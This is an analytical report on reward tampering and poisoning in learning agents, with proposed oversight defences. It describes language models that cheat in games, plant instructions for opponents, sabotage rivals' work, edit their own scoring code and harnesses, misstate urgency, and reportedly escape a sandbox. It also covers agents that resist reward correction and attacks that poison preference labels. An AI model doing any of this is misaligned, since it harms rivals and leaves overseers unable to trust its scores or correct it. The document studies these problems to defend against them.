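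However, this guarantee has a serious gap when rewards are tampered with, because McMahan and colleagues measure performance by the reward the agent receives after the attack. A player who gets a false reward of 1 for throwing rock against paper scores very well by that measure while its owner loses every round. The grid experiments don't test changed rewards.

McMahan and colleagues also warn that even the best defence may help little against too powerful an attacker, so the victim needs better detection to limit what the attacker can do. Each reliable check rules out some manipulations and can raise the value that the defence guarantees.

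### Training against attackers

A neural network can also learn to cope with false rewards by training on them. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) builds on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a network that trains on many related tasks and then uses its recent actions and rewards to choose actions in a new one. Its parameters stay fixed during the new task, but a tamperer can still influence its choices because the rewards are part of its input.

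In one attack, the agent receives a false reward with probability ε (0.4 in the main tests) in each round and the true reward otherwise. The attacker is penalized during training if its changes exceed a set budget. It tries to minimize the agent's true reward rather than steer the agent toward a particular policy.

The network and its attackers train together on 200 tasks, with one attacker for each task:

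1. The network plays 500 rounds of every task while the attackers change some of its rewards.
2. Each attacker adjusts its changes to reduce the network's true reward.
3. The network learns to predict the best action from the corrupted record, using correct answers supplied by the researchers.

After 20 repetitions, the researchers tested the trained network, AT-DPT, on new tasks, each with five actions whose average rewards were between 0 and 1. They compared it with the original DPT and with Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for choosing between actions with uncertain rewards. They also included a version of each algorithm designed to resist false rewards. Robust UCB, for example, ignores the highest and lowest rewards it has received for each action.

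The table shows total regret over 500 rounds, measured by the true rewards. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Learner | Attacker trained against it | Random changes | No tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AT-DPT** | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| **DPT** | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| **Thompson sampling** | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| **Robust Thompson sampling** | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| **UCB** | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
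| **Robust UCB** | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT did far better than the others against trained attackers, and its regret stayed below 30 when it faced attackers trained against other learners. Even after the researchers tuned them for these tests, the two robust algorithms did only slightly better than the ordinary versions. With its designers' recommended settings, robust Thompson sampling did worse than the ordinary version.

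These attacks were not especially stealthy. Within its budget, the attacker could shift the rewards of all five actions by more than 1.3 at once, which is more than the whole range of their average rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that AT-DPT does well partly because it has learned which rewards are plausible in these tasks. This would help less against an attacker who keeps rewards within the plausible range.

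AT-DPT is also weaker against attackers that adjust to its behaviour. Against an adaptive attacker, the network trained only on fixed attackers had a regret of 88, about the same as the 90 for ordinary Thompson sampling. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the regret to 37. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that this kind of training typically takes a lot of computing power and that more sophisticated attacks may still defeat the network.

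The training also requires knowing the best action in every practice task. When the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the correct answers with the second-best action, AT-DPT's regret against its own attacker rose from 24 to 41.

### The price of protection

A defence can make an agent do worse when nobody is tampering with its rewards. In the tests above, AT-DPT's regret on clean rewards was 13.0, compared with 8.7 for Thompson sampling. If an attacker interferes with probability p, using AT-DPT reduces expected regret by 70.1·p and increases it by 4.3·(1 − p). These amounts are equal when p is about 6 per cent, so AT-DPT is worth using if a trained attack is more likely than that. The same calculation gives about 15 per cent for the version trained on adaptive attackers, whose regret on clean rewards was 21.3.

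AT-DPT had the highest regret of all six learners when the reward changes were random. Training against attackers doesn't necessarily protect an agent from accidental errors.

AT-DPT's disadvantage without tampering was larger in a task where the agent had to find one of two goals in a small grid. AT-DPT collected 267 points per episode, 13 per cent less than DPT's 307. When each faced an attacker trained against it, AT-DPT collected 242 points and DPT 144.

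Banihashem and colleagues' defence can also lower the agent's average reward when no attacker has changed the rewards. If the true rewards for A and B were 0.65 and 0.55, the suspicious agent would choose each half of the time, because it cannot tell whether an attacker produced the gap. It would then average 0.6 instead of 0.65. It could avoid this loss by assuming that any attacker would use a margin below 0.1, but then it would have no protection against one that used 0.1.

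Protection isn't always expensive. McMahan and colleagues' agent lost nothing by avoiding the unmonitored areas, since a safe route was just as good.

### When the opponents are learning too

All the defended agents discussed so far act alone. McMahan and colleagues say their results also hold for several victims, but they treat the victims as one agent with a joint policy, which may require the victims to coordinate their actions. A team could do this, but rivals may have no reason to cooperate on a defence.

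Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, study how two players can learn a zero-sum game from records when an attacker may replace a fraction ε of them. They find that single-agent results don't carry over directly, partly because finding an equilibrium takes more data. A single agent can learn a good policy from records that cover that policy, but two players also need records of what happens when either departs from the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium uses every throw, so the players need records of all nine combinations. An attacker who wants them to believe that rock against rock is the equilibrium needs only the five that involve rock.

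With good enough data, Nika and colleagues can limit the harm, which they measure as the total the two players could gain if each switched to its best reply while the other's policy stayed the same. Leaving aside an error that shrinks with more data, their limit is proportional to ε, the share of records changed, and they prove that no method can avoid harm of at least that order. If only the original records are sure to cover the necessary combinations, and the attacker may have removed some of them, the general limit grows like √ε instead. Ignoring constants, replacing 1 per cent of the records then adds 0.1 to the limit instead of 0.01. If the learners neither know ε nor have records that cover the whole game well, no method is guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

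*Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2024) gives guarantees for live play in which all players learn at once. Its algorithm predicts that each action's next reward will be similar to its last. This works well when the opponent uses the same algorithm, because the opponent's behaviour then changes gradually. In a two-player zero-sum game without interference, a player's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts.

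Tampering with a player's own rewards can add to its regret in proportion to the total change. Tampering with its opponent's rewards adds only about the square root of the total change, because it affects the player only by making the opponent less predictable. Ignoring constants, a total change of 400 can add 400 to the player's regret if made to its own rewards, but adds only 20 if made to its opponent's. The player's learning algorithm doesn't need to know how much tampering there is.

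These limits are calculated with the true rewards. If they are calculated with the altered rewards instead, tampering with a player's own rewards also adds only a square-root term, because the player still does well by the rewards it receives. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) uses the same model of corrupted play and also distinguishes the two measures.

The guarantee depends heavily on how Tsuchiya and colleagues count changes to the rewards. Their players see what every action would have earned, and each round's count is the largest change to any of those rewards, even for actions the player didn't take. The guarantee is therefore much weaker against the redesigns that Ma and colleagues propose, which keep the total change to received rewards small by altering rewards that learners rarely receive.

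The mafia boss is an example. The prisoner's dilemma isn't zero-sum, but Tsuchiya and colleagues prove a similar result for general-sum games, using a stricter kind of regret. Once both prisoners stay silent, the boss's played cost stops growing, but the reward each prisoner would have received for informing is still −2.5 instead of −1. The count therefore rises by 1.5 per prisoner each round, and the limit on regret rises in proportion to the length of play. By the true rewards, each prisoner would get 1 more per round by informing. A better algorithm couldn't prevent this loss, because a prisoner who sees only the altered rewards can't tell them apart from those of a game in which silence really is the better choice.

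## What does this mean for overseeing agents whose rewards can be edited?

An agent whose rewards have been changed still learns the way its designers intended. The fault is in the rewards, so checking only how well the agent learns won't reveal it.

The rival that learns to play rock against an opponent that always plays paper scores very well on its altered rewards, while its owner loses nearly every round. If an overseer gives it a new game with genuine rewards, it learns that game as well as any other agent would.

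The argument that this is a problem for oversight has four steps:

1. A no-regret learner has low regret by the rewards it receives, whoever set them.
2. If those rewards make the target action better by a fixed margin, the learner chooses it in all but a vanishing share of rounds.
3. A test that measures the agent by the rewards it receives will therefore show that it is doing well.
4. An overseer who watches only the agent's behaviour can't tell that somebody has changed its rewards.

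Steps 1 and 2 are theorems about no-regret learners, and step 3 follows from step 1. Step 4 is an inference that is sometimes false. For example, anyone who knows the rules of rock-paper-scissors can see that an agent throwing rock against an opponent who always plays paper has learned the wrong thing.

But an overseer can't tell from poor results alone whether an agent's rewards were edited, because a bad learner loses too. Some tampering even improves results, as it did for the mafia boss's prisoners, so an overseer who watched only their losses would see nothing to investigate. Step 4 is most plausible when the goal is hard to write down and the overseer can measure success only by the reward itself. The theorems don't cover large neural networks that compete with each other, so extending the argument to them is also an inference.

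### When an agent has reason to change its own reward

An overseer also has to consider tampering by the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues study this with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how an agent's decisions affect the world and its rewards. An agent, however capable, can gain by causing a change only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that change, to a reward. The diagrams can therefore rule out an incentive to cause the change, but they can't prove that one exists.

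In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. It is meant to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the mistake, or step on squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary learner earns the most reward by switching the rewards so that both are rewarded, then collecting both.

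One remedy is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function, so that rewriting the function doesn't make any outcome look better. However, the agent's later actions will follow whatever function it has then, and an agent that plans for this has a reason to keep its function unchanged. In the example, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If the agent instead plans as though it will always pursue its current reward, it has no reason to seek or prevent a change, so it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

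Two other designs let the agent anticipate corrections. A direct learner tries to maximise the intended reward, using the user's feedback as evidence of what that reward is. A counterfactual learner pursues the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there.

Everitt and colleagues analyse tampering by the agent. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to an edit by a rival.

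| Design | In the rocks and diamonds example | When a rival edits the reward function |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | Changes its rewards and collects both | Follows the new rewards, and may help with edits that raise them |
| **Uses its current reward, plans for changes** | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Tries to prevent the edit, but follows the new rewards if it fails |
| **Uses its current reward, ignores possible changes** | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | Doesn't resist, and follows the new rewards |
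| **Direct learner** | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | Ignores the edit if it knows that the source is untrustworthy |
| **Counterfactual learner** | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | Follows the edit if it would also have happened under the safe policy |

Removing an agent's reason to tamper therefore does little to protect it from others. The direct learner does best, but only if it can tell whose feedback to trust. Its designer has to specify how the feedback relates to the intended reward. Designers often assume that feedback comes from a roughly rational user, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't hold for data the agent has tampered with. It doesn't hold for a rival's false data either.

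The results also depend on assumptions that competition can break, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If rivals can see the reward function and react to it, an agent may gain by changing it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Firm 1's owner gained in a similar way by giving its agent a bonus for output.

An agent may also leave its reward function unchanged but feed that function false information. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera. They propose basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on the latest image. An agent that predicts future observations has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, so false pictures wouldn't raise its reward. The solution works in their example because the first observations are accurate and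 the agent can restore its view later. A rival who controlled the camera from the start could remove both conditions.

### Influencing the people who give feedback

If an agent learns its reward from human feedback, a competitor can change that reward by influencing the human, without touching any code. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes this problem with a hypothetical game about making vaccines.

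The game has two teams, each made up of a human and an AI assistant. There are two types of vaccine, and the assistants can make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. If θ is the weight that a human gives to type 1, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type, the result is worth

θ·N₁ + (1 − θ)·N₂

to that human's team. The assistants don't know θ and have to learn it from what the humans say they prefer. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's human withholds an honest answer. That human does best to give in, so the assistant on that team learns the wrong reward or none at all.

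Ward and colleagues propose giving each assistant a shared value prior, which is the assumption that all humans want similar things. Statements from the other team's human are then evidence about the assistant's own goal, so silencing that human would destroy useful information.

In the vaccine game, the assumption removes the reason for the threat if the two humans' values of θ differ by less than 1/18. Suppose the manipulating assistant's human prefers type 1, so their θ is above 1/2, and the other human prefers type 2, so theirs is below 1/2. The first human's θ must then be below 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9. Making 90 of type 1 is therefore worth less than 90 × 5/9 = 50 to the first team, while making 50 of each is worth 50. The assistant can thus learn from the other human's honest answer that it should make both types.

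The assumption can also be wrong. If the first human's θ is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1, making 90 of type 1 is worth 81 to the first team, but an assistant that relies on the shared value prior makes 50 of each and gets 50. An owner who suspects that the other side wants something different would rather not use that prior. The proposed remedy doesn't apply to zero-sum games, where the two sides want opposite things.

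Even when the assumption is right, its effect may not last. In an online discussion of the proposal, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that an assistant will eventually learn all it can about its own reward and can then start manipulating. Ward (2022) replied that assistants might stay uncertain for longer if human preferences change over time. He added that he wasn't sure he endorsed the shared value prior, though he still considered it the right type of solution. Ward and colleagues also warn that an assistant could interrogate the other human for as much information as possible, and that influencing people may sometimes be worth more than learning from them.

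In the same informal summary of the work, Ward gives a theorem relevant to step 4 above. If a manipulator can make its targets behave in any way, and has no preference about which target behaves in which way, an observer can't use a target's behaviour to learn anything about what the target wants. This holds even when no manipulation has taken place, as long as the observer can't rule it out. Both assumptions about the manipulator are extreme. Most tamperers have only partial control and want something specific, so an overseer who knows which behaviour would benefit a rival can look for it.

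### What language models have done

In recent experiments, language models have interfered with opponents, shared work and their own scoring. None of these experiments involved an agent that changes a rival's rewards during training, but each covers part of that situation.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave language models a chance to cheat while playing text-based games. The eight two-player games included Battleship, a blind auction and several negotiations. Each model could also use a simulated file system. One file contained both players' private instructions. Anything the model wrote in another file would be shown to the opponent on every turn. The prompt told the model to follow the game's rules but not whether it could use these files, and the software recorded each use.

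The researchers tested 12 models, each in runs of three games. On average, the models read the opponent's instructions in 17.5 per cent of runs and wrote to the opponent in 3.8 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to the opponent in 31.4 per cent of runs, and without it the second average would be 1.3 per cent. Seven of the 12 models never wrote to the opponent. In a game about dividing two dollars, Gemini decided to plant an instruction for its opponent to accept any offer. Telling the models that their opponent was weak or strong made little difference.

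Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity, although some models' written reasoning shows that they knew they were gaining an unfair advantage. These models are also older than the best ones now available. The experiment resembles tampering against a rival because it has a real opponent and a way to influence it. But the model changes what the opponent reads and leaves its reward unchanged. The opponent also isn't training, so the false message can't teach it anything that would outlast the run.

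In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested whether competing agents would interfere with each other's work. Two copies of the same model each had their own software release to prepare on a shared system. The system also let each agent cancel the other's jobs, which could reduce the other's score from 100 to 0. In the competitive version, each agent's reward depended on the difference between the two scores.

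How the system presented the option strongly affected whether an agent interfered. When the list of suggested actions left out interference, none of the three models in the main experiment interfered, although they still had the tool to do so. When the list included the option and stated its effect on the competition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes of a test in which older models did so nine times out of ten.

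The agents were in real competition and had a motive to harm each other, but they did so by damaging each other's work and left the scoring rule alone. Kanchi's result also suggests that someone who controls an agent's list of options can steer it into causing harm without changing its reward or permissions, and that the harm will appear in the logs as the agent's own choice.

### Agents that edit their own scoring

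A self-improving agent rewrites its own harness, the code that runs its language model, gives the model tools and often helps measure its results. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for changes that made such agents appear better without improving them, or that broke rules about access and record-keeping. One example is a two-line edit that saves a perfect score in place of the measured accuracy.

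To measure how well language models could find such edits, the researchers inserted pairs of harmful and harmless edits into real harness changes. They then used one of the cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, to audit published records from five systems. Four of these improve their own harness, and the fifth, ScientistOne, does research and edits its workspace. The table shows how often the auditor reported tampering and the average number of reported problems that the final best agents had inherited.

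| System | Iterations with reported tampering | Problems inherited by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| **ADAS** | 84.6% | Records don't show ancestry |
| **HyperAgents** | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| **DGM** | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| **ScientistOne** | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| **AFlow** | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some problems appeared during the first ten iterations and remained after 80 to 100. If an agent corrupts its own measure of success early on, every later version is selected with a faulty measure.

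On the inserted edits, Luna found 74.9 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones, though the true rates could be higher or lower. At the reported false-alarm rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers designed the inserted harmless edits to resemble tampering.

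The agents in the audit changed their own code and had no opponent, so the audit resembles tampering against a rival less than the two-player experiments do. In another respect the resemblance is closer, because the agents changed how a system measured success and the change affected later versions.

### Changing the feedback a model learns from

A third party can also change the feedback that a language model trains on. Developers often collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and train a model to favour the preferred ones. Direct preference optimisation does this without a separate reward function, so the preference labels take the place of a reward. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies an attacker who reverses some of these labels to make the model adopt a policy of the attacker's choice.

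The analysis covers a simple class of models that score each response with a weighted sum of its features. Reversing a label then changes the training gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, by a fixed amount whatever the current weights are. At the attacker's target policy, the clean data produce a gradient that pulls the model away from the target. The attacker has to find labels whose reversal cancels that pull. If g is the size of the pull and β is a setting that controls how strongly each comparison affects training,

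number of reversed labels ≥ g / (2β).

With a pull of 2 and a β of 0.1, the attacker has to reverse at least 10 labels. The paper also gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can reach the target. A developer can use these conditions to show that a particular attack is impossible, but a dataset that doesn't meet them may still be safe.

In one experiment with 50 comparisons from a public dataset, the paper's two methods found the same seven labels to reverse. The policy trained on the altered data was 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean data. The researchers had chosen a target that those seven reversals could reach, so the experiment doesn't show how often an attacker could reach a target of its own choosing. Deciding whether any set of reversals would work is NP-hard in general.

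This is the language-model evidence closest to editing somebody else's reward, because one party changes what another party's model learns. It is still quite different from the competitive case, because only one model is learning and nobody is playing against it. The theory also covers a much simpler model than the large networks that companies deploy.

### Limiting who can edit rewards

The most basic protection is to separate the right to train or run an agent from the right to edit its rewards. In a competitive game, no player should be able to change another player's reward function, reward signal or training records.

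Some systems already separate access in this way. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models can improve an agent's harness. The model making the improvements can read test results but can write only to the harness and its own workspace, so it cannot change the scoring code. *CORAL* (2026) describes a system in which agents can submit programs and see their scores but can neither read nor change the grading code.

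An overseer should check that such a barrier works in practice. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) reports that CORAL's default setup links the grading code into every agent's workspace, where the agent can read it. The researchers had to add a layer that blocked this access before they could compare protected and exposed versions. They may have used a different version of CORAL from the one originally described, but anyone who relied on that description alone could have been wrong about what the agents could see.

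Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable, because a capable enough agent may get around most defences. According to Kanchi, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Access controls also can't stop harm through permitted actions. Kanchi tested two defences in a simulated security team, where two agents competed for help with their incidents. Both defences blocked every attempt to change the other agent's incident, and avoidable missed deadlines fell from 15 and 14 out of 40 to no more than 1. But an agent could still move ahead of the other by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, and neither defence detected this. The same problem arises when a competitor manipulates a human into giving false feedback,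 because the human is allowed to give feedback. It also arises when a downloaded training opponent loses on purpose, or when an agent misuses a permitted channel for sending rewards.

### Keeping versions of the reward

A versioned reward system would store every reward function, who approved it and which rounds used it. If somebody changed a prisoner's reward for informing from −1 to −2.5, the overseer could look up when it changed and who approved it.

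Kanchi uses this kind of record to show which agent is responsible for each task. It also logs every action, and each entry depends on a code calculated from the one before, so the codes no longer match if someone alters an old entry. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses a similar code to check that the grading program matches the released version. It also flags suspicious changes, such as a reward file that existed before grading began. Neither study keeps versions of a reward function that an agent learns from, so the case for doing so rests on analogy.

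Saved versions of the reward function would be particularly useful for repairing the damage. Restoring the old reward function doesn't immediately restore the old behaviour, and the mafia boss's prisoners could stay silent long after the tampering ended. An overseer who had saved the agents' policies with each reward version could go back to the last policies from before the change. Without saved policies, the overseer could still learn from the record what had happened, but the agents would have to unlearn the new behaviour themselves.

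A version history doesn't show whether an approved reward is a good one. It also doesn't show whether rewards were changed on their way to the agent, unless the system logs the rewards the agent receives as well as the function that should have produced them.

### Scoring agents independently

The third proposal is to measure success with code that neither the agent nor its competitors can change. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this in *RewardHackingAgents* with agents that build machine-learning models. In the unprotected version, an agent could raise its reported score by editing the scoring code or training on the test answers.

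Without protection, scripted attempts to edit the scoring code or train on the test answers succeeded in every episode. When the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy of the code outside the workspace, edits to the scoring code no longer affected the result, but every attempt to train on the test answers still succeeded. When they blocked only access to the answers, attempts to train on them failed, but every edit to the scoring code still succeeded. With both protections, neither attack succeeded in any of 120 episodes for either of the two language models they used.

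They also ran agents that had no instructions to cheat. With both language models, these agents edited the scoring code in exactly half of the episodes and never tried to train on the test answers. External scoring made the edits useless but increased the typical running time by 25 to 31 per cent. The rate of exactly half may reflect the way the agents worked more than a general tendency to cheat, because the researchers combined results from two kinds of agent, and one kind may have edited the code every time and the other never. Both models were also fairly weak.

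A separate scorer can still give the wrong answer if it depends on something the agent controls. *BenchShield* (2026) describes two agents that got full marks from isolated scorers. One was asked to prove a theorem and submitted files that switched off a check the scorer relied on. The other produced a correct result by a method that the task prohibited. An overseer can catch the second agent only by knowing how it reached its result.

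In a competitive game, the results of independent scoring also depend on the opponent. Suppose an overseer tests the agent that has learned to throw rock every time against an opponent that throws rock, paper and scissors equally often. The agent averages 0 by the real rules, as any policy would, so the test doesn't reveal the problem. Against an opponent that always throws paper, the same agent loses every round. The overseer therefore needs to test against opponents that look for weaknesses, including the actual competitor where possible. Even these tests may miss an agent that plays badly only after a secret trigger.

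### Could the tamperer edit the model instead?

Someone who can edit an agent's rewards might also be able to edit the agent itself, which would make protecting the rewards pointless. This is true of an insider with access to the whole system, who could replace the trained model with another one.

Many people and programs can influence rewards without access to the model, including suppliers of recorded games, people who label responses, and opponents. A developer who protects only the model does not stop any of them from doing so.

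Changing an agent's rewards also requires less knowledge of the model than editing its neural network directly. The tamperer doesn't have to work out which of the network's many weights to change, because training on the changed rewards adjusts them.

Changing an agent's rewards can also be harder to detect than changing the trained model directly. A developer can record a code calculated from the finished model and use it later to check whether anyone has altered the model. A model that learned from false rewards passes this check because the developer's own training process produced it. A tamperer with access to both the model and the rewards may therefore still prefer to change the rewards.

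### Would a protected agent resist correction?

Making an agent immune to changes in its reward could also stop its owner from correcting mistakes. For example, the agent that avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks had the wrong reward from the start, and it resists the correction for the same reason it would resist a rival's edit. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward from accidents or to let the user change it.

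Developers may make that choice without realising it. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some common learning algorithms naturally take future changes to their reward into account, while others, such as Q-learning, ignore them.

Defences that make an agent suspicious of its rewards have a similar drawback. Banihashem and colleagues' defended agent would follow a genuine correction only half of the time if the correction looked like an attack. If a direct learner's model of the user is wrong, it may also treat a genuine correction as uninformative and ignore it.

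The objection is strongest against designs in which the agent decides which changes to accept. An overseer can instead use an agent that has no reason to seek or resist changes to its reward, and use access controls to limit who can make them. The owner can then correct the reward without the agent resisting, while the controls prevent a rival from changing it. Everitt and colleagues suggest something similar for agents that learn their reward. Such an agent could plan for future corrections but be indifferent to changes in the learning process, so the user could still replace that process if it started to go wrong.

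This arrangement depends entirely on the controls over who can edit the reward. An agent that is indifferent to reward changes won't resist a rival who has stolen the owner's password, and it has no reason to report the change. The owner could require two people to approve each new reward version, but this would slow corrections. That delay may matter if the agent is already doing harm, so the owner also needs a way to stop the agent without changing its reward.
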